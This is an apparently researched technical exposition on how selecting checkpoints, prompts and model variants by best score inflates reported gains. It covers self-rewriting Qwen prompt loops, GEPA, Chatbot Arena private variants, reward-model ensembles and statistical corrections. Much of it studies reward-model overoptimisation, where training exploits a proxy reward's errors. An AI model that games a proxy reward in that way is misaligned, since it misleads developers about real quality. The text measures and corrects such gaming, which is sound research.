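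## Choosing checkpoints, prompts and systems by their best score

Developers usually end a project with several versions of a system, such as checkpoints saved during training, repeated training runs or differently worded prompts. They typically test every version and keep the one with the best average score. This selection is in addition to any selection of individual outputs. Each average comes from a limited set of test items, so a version can come first because those items happen to suit it. This sampling error remains even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

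### The peak of a training curve

Suppose a model's true accuracy has levelled off at 70%, and the developer tests 20 more checkpoints on the same 200 questions. For any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The difference between their measured accuracies has a variance of 0.10/200. Each checkpoint contributes half of that variance, so each score has an error of its own with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 73%. Reporting it would overstate the model's accuracy by about 3 points.

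The 200 questions may also be unusually easy or hard for all 20 checkpoints. This shared error is larger, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but it doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest, so it still averages zero after selection.

A flat but noisy curve can also look like overoptimisation, because the scores on both sides of its highest point are lower by definition. To find out whether quality really fell after the peak, the developer has to retest the peak checkpoint and the later ones on new questions.

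If a reward model does the scoring, a checkpoint's average score contains error from the chance selection of prompts and error from the reward model itself. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts with the same reward model removes the first kind of error but leaves the reward model's own errors, such as a preference for long answers.

### Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions

In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured the sampling error directly. In their main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters tried to improve its own instruction, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it read the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of n items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into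 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and grade-school maths (GSM8K). All three have known answers, and Hu and Tang kept 600 items per task out of the loop to measure real accuracy.

In an exploratory stage, they scored every proposed instruction on the 600 held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4–39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. When they used 16 items to select the best of the four rewrites, its true advantage over the group's average was 1–51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task.

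When most changes are harmful, accepting those with a measured improvement creates a bias even if there is only one candidate at a time. Suppose that every rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points. About 16% of rewrites will still appear to help, with an average measured gain of 2.6 points. An optimisation loop that accepts these rewrites will record steady gains while its true accuracy falls.

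The researchers then wrote down their hypotheses and ran a study to test them, with eight runs for each combination of settings. They drew the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so n affected only the scoring. These are the results, in percentage points, for loops that accepted any measured improvement.

| Model and task | Real gain, n = 16 | Final score minus held-out accuracy, n = 16 | Real gain, n = 256 | Final score minus held-out accuracy, n = 256 |
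|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13–20 points with 16 items and by 1–5 points with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Using more items also produced better instructions on TREC, but not detectably on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points, but their instructions did not improve.

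### Reusing a selection set

These loops used the same selection items in every round, as most such systems do. If the current instruction won partly by luck, its inflated score carries over into the next comparison. A slightly better challenger will then look worse unless it is equally lucky on the same items. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

Their data are consistent with it. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 the selection model predicted. Changes accepted later had to beat an instruction that had already won on the same items, and they overstated their gain by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicted for a fresh selection set. The errors still accumulated. Averaged over all the settings, the current instruction's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6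 in rounds 11 to 20.

Drawing new items every round did worse than reusing the same ones in the one setting where the researchers tried it, TREC with 64 items. The loops accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and ended with a real gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each new draw is another chance to accept a harmful one by mistake. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

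### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A more demanding acceptance rule should also keep out harmful changes. The researchers tried three such rules with 16 selection items. One required a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level. Another chose the best rewrite on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third was a version of the Bayesian threshold described earlier, with its prior taken from pilot runs.

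None of them reliably improved complete runs. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and the split-half rule ended 1.6 points below it. The significance test missed 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. With 16 items, a rewrite can pass that test only if it fixes at least five more answers than it breaks, an apparent gain of 31 points. The test accepted three changes in 32 runs, while the simple rule accepted 69.

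The Bayesian rule did help with single decisions on fresh items. The average decision under the simple rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of cases instead of 44%. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared over complete runs. If luck has inflated the incumbent's score, candidates already need a higher score to replace it, and a stricter rule mostly blocks real improvements.

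### Large reported gains from prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in GEPA, a tool that rewrites a prompt after examining its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the task model, 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, the validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and held-out accuracy by 1.2. With 256 items, the two measures differed by no more than 3 points. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them.

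The larger validation set made the score more accurate but did not lead to better prompts. Scoring a candidate on 256 items takes 16 times as many answers as scoring it on 16, so the tool can try far fewer candidates on a fixed budget. After 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had collected 91 candidate programs with 16 items and 9 with 256, and the real gains were similar. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, allowed a cleaner comparison because it proposed almost exactly the same instructions in both conditions. On TREC, choosing among those instructions with 256 items gave a real gain of 11.4 points, compared with 5.8 for 16 items. A larger evaluation set therefore improves the choice among given candidates, but a developer with a fixed budget has to weigh this against trying more candidates.

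Selection can also distort the baseline. In another test, the researchers restarted the Qwen3.5-4B loop from a stronger instruction that an earlier run had produced, and they chose that run before looking at held-out accuracy. If they had picked the most accurate instruction, luck in its score would have made later gains look too small. After the restart, loops with 16 items recorded an average gain of 14.8 points on TREC, while real accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

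### Testing the winner on separate items

The simplest and most useful correction in this study was to score the original and current instructions, near the end of a run, on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 scorings, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Using the loop's own data to shrink each winner's advantage also removed most of the average bias, but left a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points because it cannot correct for luck that all the candidates share.

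An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of audit items, so the published errors imply that a standard error of 2 points would take about 430 items.

A developer may also want to know how well a whole search procedure works, including the step of picking a winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for this. Once the search has ended, the developer fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate pool of test items. The method repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the prompts' weighted average score. The estimate is the average over many splits, and its confidence interval accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the scores.

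The weights vary smoothly with the scores because the proof of the confidence interval does not cover a rule that takes only the top prompt. The method therefore estimates a weighted average of the shortlisted prompts' performance. In the main experiments, each prompt's weight was proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two prompts that score 80% and 60% would then get weights of 55% and 45%, for an estimate of 71%. A developer who deploys only the better prompt should expect a higher score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate need not match the performance of the prompt the search returned. Their guarantee also applies only to the fixed shortlist, not to the results of running the search again.

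### Agent harnesses and lucky reference scores

An agent's harness is the code and text around its language model, including its instructions, tools and checks. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose two changes to a harness in each round, and kept the better one if it satisfied a set of rules. The main task was trip planning, and a program scored the plans from 0 to 1. They used 48 tasks to develop the harness and reserved another 72 for the final evaluation.

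They also prove a limit on how much selection can inflate the winner's score:

average overstatement ≤ s × √(2 log K)

K is the number of candidates and s is the size of the random error in each score. The limit rises slowly with the number of candidates. In this experiment, one run through the 48 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023, which gives a limit of 0.049 for 10 candidates and 0.060 for 30. Averaging four runs per candidate halves both limits.

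After accepting a change, the researchers ran the new harness again and used the fresh score as the reference for the next round. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell on the rerun in the three rounds they single out, from 0.316 to 0.282, from 0.327 to 0.288 and from 0.323 to 0.305. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the three accepted changes averaged 0.378 both when they were selected and when they were rerun. In two of those three rounds, the rules had rejected a higher-scoring candidate because the agent never used the proposed tool, so the accepted changes were selected less on their scores.

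An earlier attempt without fresh scores went wrong when one lucky evaluation set the reference too high, and the loop then rejected eight candidates in a row. This is the same problem as lock-in, although here the luck came from random variation between runs. Rerunning the same 48 tasks removes that variation, but not the luck in which tasks the researchers chose. Detecting that luck requires the separate 72 tasks.

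The gains on those 72 tasks were real. The smaller model's score rose from 0.164 to 0.297, almost the same increase as on the development tasks, and the larger model's rose from 0.323 to 0.442. Some of these scores were measured on different nights, and scores could drift by up to 0.05 between nights, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. Choosing by the best score can therefore work well when the real differences between candidates are large compared with the noise.

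### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several private variants there and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

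The paper uses a simulation to estimate how much a company gains by publishing its best variant, but it reports the result inconsistently. A summary of the findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. On the usual Elo scale, leads of 50 and 100 points correspond to win rates of 57% and 64%.

They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, identical copies should differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Publishing the higher of the two scores would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that sampling error alone would seldom produce.

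Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the bias is around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed in the variants' scores. A rough calculation supports Arena's smaller figure for sampling error. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

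The two sides partly measure different things. Singh and colleagues count real differences between variants as part of the gain, whereas Arena counts only luck and argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If voters really do prefer one variant, its score will stay high however many new votes are collected. The ranking can still mislead if a rival of equal ability submitted only one model, or if the winning variant suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. Publishing every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would let readers see how much selection took place.

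Arena denies that it favours large companies and says any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows. If a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena also planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the published score still included 3,000 votes from before the developer chose that variant, the new votes would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points.

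### What carries over to reinforcement learning from human feedback

The self-rewriting loops and the trip-planning experiment scored answers by fixed rules, so their inflation came from sampling error and not from a reward model's mistakes. It shrank towards zero as the number of items grew. In RLHF, unlimited prompts would remove the sampling error from a checkpoint's average proxy score, but the score would still include the reward model's overestimates.

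Sampling error is often the smaller problem in RLHF, because a reward model can score thousands of outputs with little compute. Suppose the difference between two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the developer tests them on 1,000 prompts, the best average will be only about 0.04 too high. A shortfall of 0.4 on a proxy gain of 1.0 would be ten times as large.

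Human ratings are much scarcer. If people compare each of ten equally good checkpoints with the starting model 200 times, the highest win rate will be about 5 percentage points too high. The chosen checkpoint's score will also be too high if a developer uses people or a held-out reward model to decide where to stop training, so measuring the re-rated gain then requires new ratings.

Lock-in carries over only to procedures where each new version must beat the current one's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues from the latest version whatever its score, so a lucky evaluation does not block later changes, though it can still lead the developer to keep the wrong checkpoint at the end.

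## Measuring and correcting the overstatement

A developer with a held-out reward model and several hundred new human comparisons can estimate how much of a reported gain is real and what caused the rest. This breakdown also helps the developer choose a correction, because each one that researchers have tested addresses only some of the causes.

### An account of one reported gain

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a language model against a proxy reward model and reports that the language model's score rose by 1.2 on the training prompts. The developer then compares the trained model with the starting model on new prompts from the same source, using the proxy, a held-out reward model and human raters.

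| Measurement | Gain | Fall from the line above | Most likely cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, training prompts | 1.20 | | |
| Proxy, new prompts | 1.00 | 0.20 | Improvement specific to the training prompts |
| Held-out model, new prompts | 0.70 | 0.30 | Errors of the proxy alone |
| People, new prompts | 0.49 | 0.21 | Errors that both reward models share |

People prefer the trained model's outputs 62% of the time, a lead of 0.49 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If their judgement is right, about two-fifths of the reported gain of 1.2 is real.

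The same reward model scored the training prompts and the new ones, so the loss of 0.20 is improvement that did not carry over to new prompts. Some of that improvement may have been real quality, such as good answers to the training questions. More varied training prompts should reduce this loss. More comparisons or several reward models should reduce the 0.30 that comes from the proxy's own errors. Neither would reduce the 0.21 much if the labellers caused the shared errors, which would require better labels or a different kind of rater.

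Careless rating could also explain much of the 0.21. If people answered a fifth of the comparisons at random, the observed 62% would correspond to 65% among careful answers. The lead would then be 0.62, leaving only 0.08 of the fall unexplained. The developer should therefore check the raters before attributing the fall to the reward models. The account also covers only human judgement, so it needs another line for correctness on tasks with checkable answers.

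### Putting the raters on one scale

Subtracting one rater's gain from another's makes sense only if both use the same scale. The zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it can differ between prompts. The developer should therefore run both language models on the same prompts and subtract their scores prompt by prompt, which cancels each prompt's zero point.

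Human results come as win rates, and a win rate levels off as the difference in quality grows. Suppose a perfectly accurate reward model gives the trained model an average lead of 1.0, but the lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The expected win rate is then 65%, compared with 73% if the lead were 1.0 on every prompt. Converting 65% back to a lead gives 0.61, so a developer who compared this with 1.0 would see a false shortfall. To avoid this, the developer can convert each prompt's score difference into a predicted win rate, average the win rates, and convert the average back into a lead. The table assumes the developer has done this for the proxy.

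Held-out reward models need a further adjustment, because a well-calibrated one understates the gain when it was not used for selection. In the earlier best-of-16 example, with equal parts quality and error, suppose both reward models shrink their scores correctly. The proxy score and true quality then both rise by 1.25, but the held-out score rises by only 0.62.

A developer can correct the held-out model's scale using a reference comparison that neither reward model influenced. For example, if people prefer the starting model to a smaller one by a lead of 0.40, but the held-out model's average difference is 0.25, the developer would multiply the held-out model's differences by 1.6. This works best if the reference gap is about as large as the gain being measured. The proxy needs no multiplier because the developer's claim is based on the win rates the proxy predicts.

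### An interval for the surviving gain

If the 62% comes from 800 comparisons on different prompts, its standard error is 1.7 percentage points and its 95% interval is 58.6% to 65.4%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.35 to 0.64. Between 29% and 53% of the reported gain is therefore real, assuming the proxy score comes from enough prompts to make its own sampling error negligible.

The developer can use a bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for every line of the table. Each repetition draws prompts at random with replacement, up to the original sample size, keeps all the ratings of each prompt together, and recalculates the table. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each line forms its interval. The developer should also resample the reference comparison and recalculate the multiplier in each repetition, because the multiplier is also uncertain. If only a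 few people supplied the ratings, the developer should resample the people as well as the prompts.

These intervals account only for sampling error, not for careless raters or for a developer having already used the same ratings to decide which version to keep.

### Correcting the claim without changing the choice

Multiplying the reported gain of 1.2 by 0.41 gives a corrected gain of about 0.49. Shrinking every output's score by the same factor would not change which outputs best-of-n picks, as in the earlier example. The factor applies only at the optimisation strength where the developer measured it, because the share of the gain that is real can fall as optimisation continues.

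Without new information, shrinking the scores changes which answer is chosen only if some scores are less certain than others. Suppose a prompt has 16 answers whose quality has a variance of 1, and the reward model's error variance is 0.25 for eight of them and 4 for the other eight. The top raw score belongs to one of the noisier eight about 85% of the time. Choosing the answer with the top raw score gives a proxy gain of 3.3 but a real gain of about 0.8.

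Multiplying all 16 scores by a quarter would correct that claim without changing which answer is chosen. If the developer instead multiplies each score by its own reliability, which is 0.8 for the more certain answers and 0.2 for the others, a different answer often ranks first, and the real gain rises to about 1.3.

A reward model normally gives a single number without indicating how uncertain it is. Researchers have tried to estimate this uncertainty from disagreement among several reward models and from how unusual an output is.

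### Reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the first approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five proxy reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five. Suppose one of the five overrates an answer by 5 points and the other four are exactly right. The mean is then 1 point too high, while the lowest score is correct. The variance is 4, so with a penalty of half the variance, the combined score is 1 point too low. An optimiser could exploit this error under the mean but would gain nothing from it under the other two rules.

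The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In one version the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the single-model average when the labels had no added noise, and about 75% higher when they did. Gold scores did not decline under the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules, but they did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

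The 75% figure is a comparison of results at the largest n, where optimisation against single reward models was already excessive. A developer who stopped at a smaller n would have avoided some of the resulting loss without using an ensemble.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean, but only about 20% when training penalised the variance. This supports the explanation that optimising the mean moves the policy towards outputs that some of the models score too highly.

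Averaging an ensemble reduces the errors that differ between its members, the 0.30 in the account above. In the earlier example of two reward models with shared errors, averaging five such models would raise the real share of the gain from 50% to 66%. Even an unlimited number could raise it only to 71%.

Coste and colleagues' five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. They differed only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels, built more diverse ensembles by varying the pretraining seed as well. These generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single reward models. But all the members of an ensemble still rewarded some of the same undesirable behaviours, so language models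 learned them anyway.

The two teams also differ on the best way to combine scores. Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked well, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation. The lowest score and the median are difficult to use partly because each member's zero point for a prompt is arbitrary. If members use different zero points, one member may always have the lowest score for reasons unrelated to quality. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

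Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three separate output layers. In reinforcement learning with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the average gold score over three runs declined less in the late stages than it did with a standard reward model. The paper justifies using only three members by citing Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth, but they report a noticeable improvement from three to four and little after that. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that added small trainable modules throughout a shared model resisted exploitation better than ensembles that varied only the output layer. This fits the general pattern, since members that share less of their network can make more varied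 errors.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues published a method for best-of-n in April 2026 that needs only one reward model. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary outputs from the language model. On an unusual output the predictor tends to be less accurate, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

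adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n then picks the output with the highest adjusted score. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The other two test sets were MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

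| Task | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The method prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and added 9.6 points at n = 512. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with n, although its figures show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. The advantage over the reward model at its best n is only 3.3 points.

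On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward score gave the best results. The reward model made results worse there, and the penalty only partly offset this. Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone achieved most of the gain. Choosing the most typical answer is therefore a strong baseline on these tasks, and the experiment gives limited evidence about what the penalty adds to a reward model that works well.

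Some of the improvement also comes from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set form, which typical answers followed but some of the answers the reward model scored highest did not. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but not all of them present it correctly. The penalty filters out many of the incorrectly presented ones. This helps with passing an automatic check but might matter much less to a human reader.

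Accuracy depends a good deal on what the predictor is trained to predict. Using the representation of a randomly initialised network as the target, instead of the reward model's, cut accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. Full-size predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy, probably because they could also reproduce unusual outputs.

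Pessimistic selection addresses errors on outputs that the reward model's training covered poorly. It does not correct errors on familiar outputs, such as a tendency to overrate length when ordinary answers are often long. It can also reject an answer that is unusual because it is exceptionally good. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, but they assume that quality depends only on familiar features, which the reward model judges perfectly, and that all its errors come from unfamiliar ones. Like the stopping rule based on the tails of the scores, the method has so far been shown to work only on tasks with checkable answers, not on human preferences.

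### Intervals for a selected winner

The simplest way to remove the selection bias from a winning checkpoint's score is to score the checkpoint again on a separate set of test items, like the 64-item audit of self-rewriting loops. If there are no spare items, the developer can widen the interval around the winning score instead.

The traditional method is the Bonferroni correction. With ten checkpoints and a permitted error rate of 5%, it gives each checkpoint an interval with an error rate of 0.5%. The chance that any of the ten intervals misses its true value is then at most 5%, so the winner's interval is valid whichever checkpoint wins. However, the intervals are wider, each extending 2.81 standard errors either way instead of 1.96.

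This is wasteful if most of the checkpoints never had a chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian developed a "zoom correction" that concentrates on the serious contenders. In its simpler version, the distance r from the winning score down to the lower end of the interval solves

error rate = sum over candidates of S(max{r, (gap − r)/3})

The gap is how far a candidate's score trails the winner's, and S(x) is the probability that a score's error exceeds x in either direction. A candidate far behind has a large gap, so its term is tiny and leaves more of the permitted error for the others. The formula for the upper end uses gap + r instead of gap − r, which makes the interval shorter on that side. This is appropriate because selection biases the winning score upwards.

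Suppose two of the ten checkpoints tie for first place and the other eight trail by 12 standard errors. The interval then runs from 2.33 standard errors below the winning score to 2.24 above it. If one checkpoint led by a very large margin, both distances would shrink to the usual 1.96. But the lower end is closer to the winning score than Bonferroni's only if the lowest-scoring checkpoint trails by more than four times the Bonferroni distance, or about 11 standard errors here. The scores of successive checkpoints from one training run are often much closer together than that.

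A developer who knows how the errors correlate can do better by simulating them instead of adding up the separate probabilities. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts have strongly correlated errors, so the improvement could be large. Another version allows for candidates with different error variances, such as systems with different numbers of votes.

Zrnic and Fithian applied the simpler approach to Chatbot Arena. At 90% confidence, their method left six models that could truly have the highest win rate, compared with nine under Bonferroni. When models were ranked by Bradley–Terry score, it left one instead of two. A developer can then collect new ratings only for the remaining models.

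The correction accounts only for sampling error in the choice between candidates. It leaves the reward model's biases in the winning score and does not change which candidate wins.

### Combining a few human ratings with many automatic ones

Human ratings can correct a reward model's average error, and a reward model can reduce the number of human ratings needed. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined the two for summaries and answers to questions. Gao, Sicilia and Shi extended the idea in August 2026 to comparisons between two systems, under the name prediction-powered evaluation. The developer collects human ratings for a random sample of prompts, computes automatic scores for all of them, and calculates

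estimated gain = human gain on rated prompts + λ × (automatic gain on unrated prompts − automatic gain on rated prompts)

The two automatic gains are equal on average because the rated prompts are a random sample. Any overstatement by the reward model affects both equally and cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Even the proxy used for the optimisation can supply the automatic scores, as long as the human ratings are new. The two kinds of rating do not need a common scale, because λ adjusts for the difference in scale.

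The automatic scores correct for luck in the sample. If the trained model happened to do unusually well on the rated prompts, the automatic gain will usually be higher on them than on the rest, and the formula lowers the estimate. With the best λ and many more unrated prompts than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences. The saving is about 25% at a correlation of 0.5, but only about 9% at 0.3.

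In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval for the human-rated gain from 0.35–0.64 to 0.37–0.62. This is a modest benefit for having to score more outputs automatically. Alternatively, the developer could keep the original interval width with 600 human comparisons instead of 800.

Chaganty and colleagues found savings of only 7–13% in practice, using about 10,000 human judgements. They show that the gain depends on two quantities, the metric's correlation ρ with the average human judgement and the ratio γ of rater noise to real variation between outputs:

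ratings needed without the metric / ratings needed with it = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For most of their rating tasks γ was close to 1, so even a perfect metric would only halve the number of ratings needed, because people would still disagree about each output. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other unbiased estimator based on the same data has a lower variance. Further savings therefore require a better metric or less noisy ratings. Asking people to edit a summary until it was acceptable, instead of grading it, cut rater noise to about a third but raised the cost of each judgement from $0.15 to $0.40.

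Modern reward models probably correlate better with human judgments than the word-overlap metrics of 2018 did. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested their approach on six machine-translation datasets and found that rating both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs. They also give a permutation test for small samples, where the usual normal approximation may fail.

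Prediction-powered evaluation corrects the average effect of every error that the new raters can recognise, whether it comes from chance, a systematic bias or unfamiliar outputs. It does not separate those causes, and it cannot correct the raters' own mistakes. It estimates only the average gain, so a developer who wants better outputs still has to improve the reward model or the selection method.
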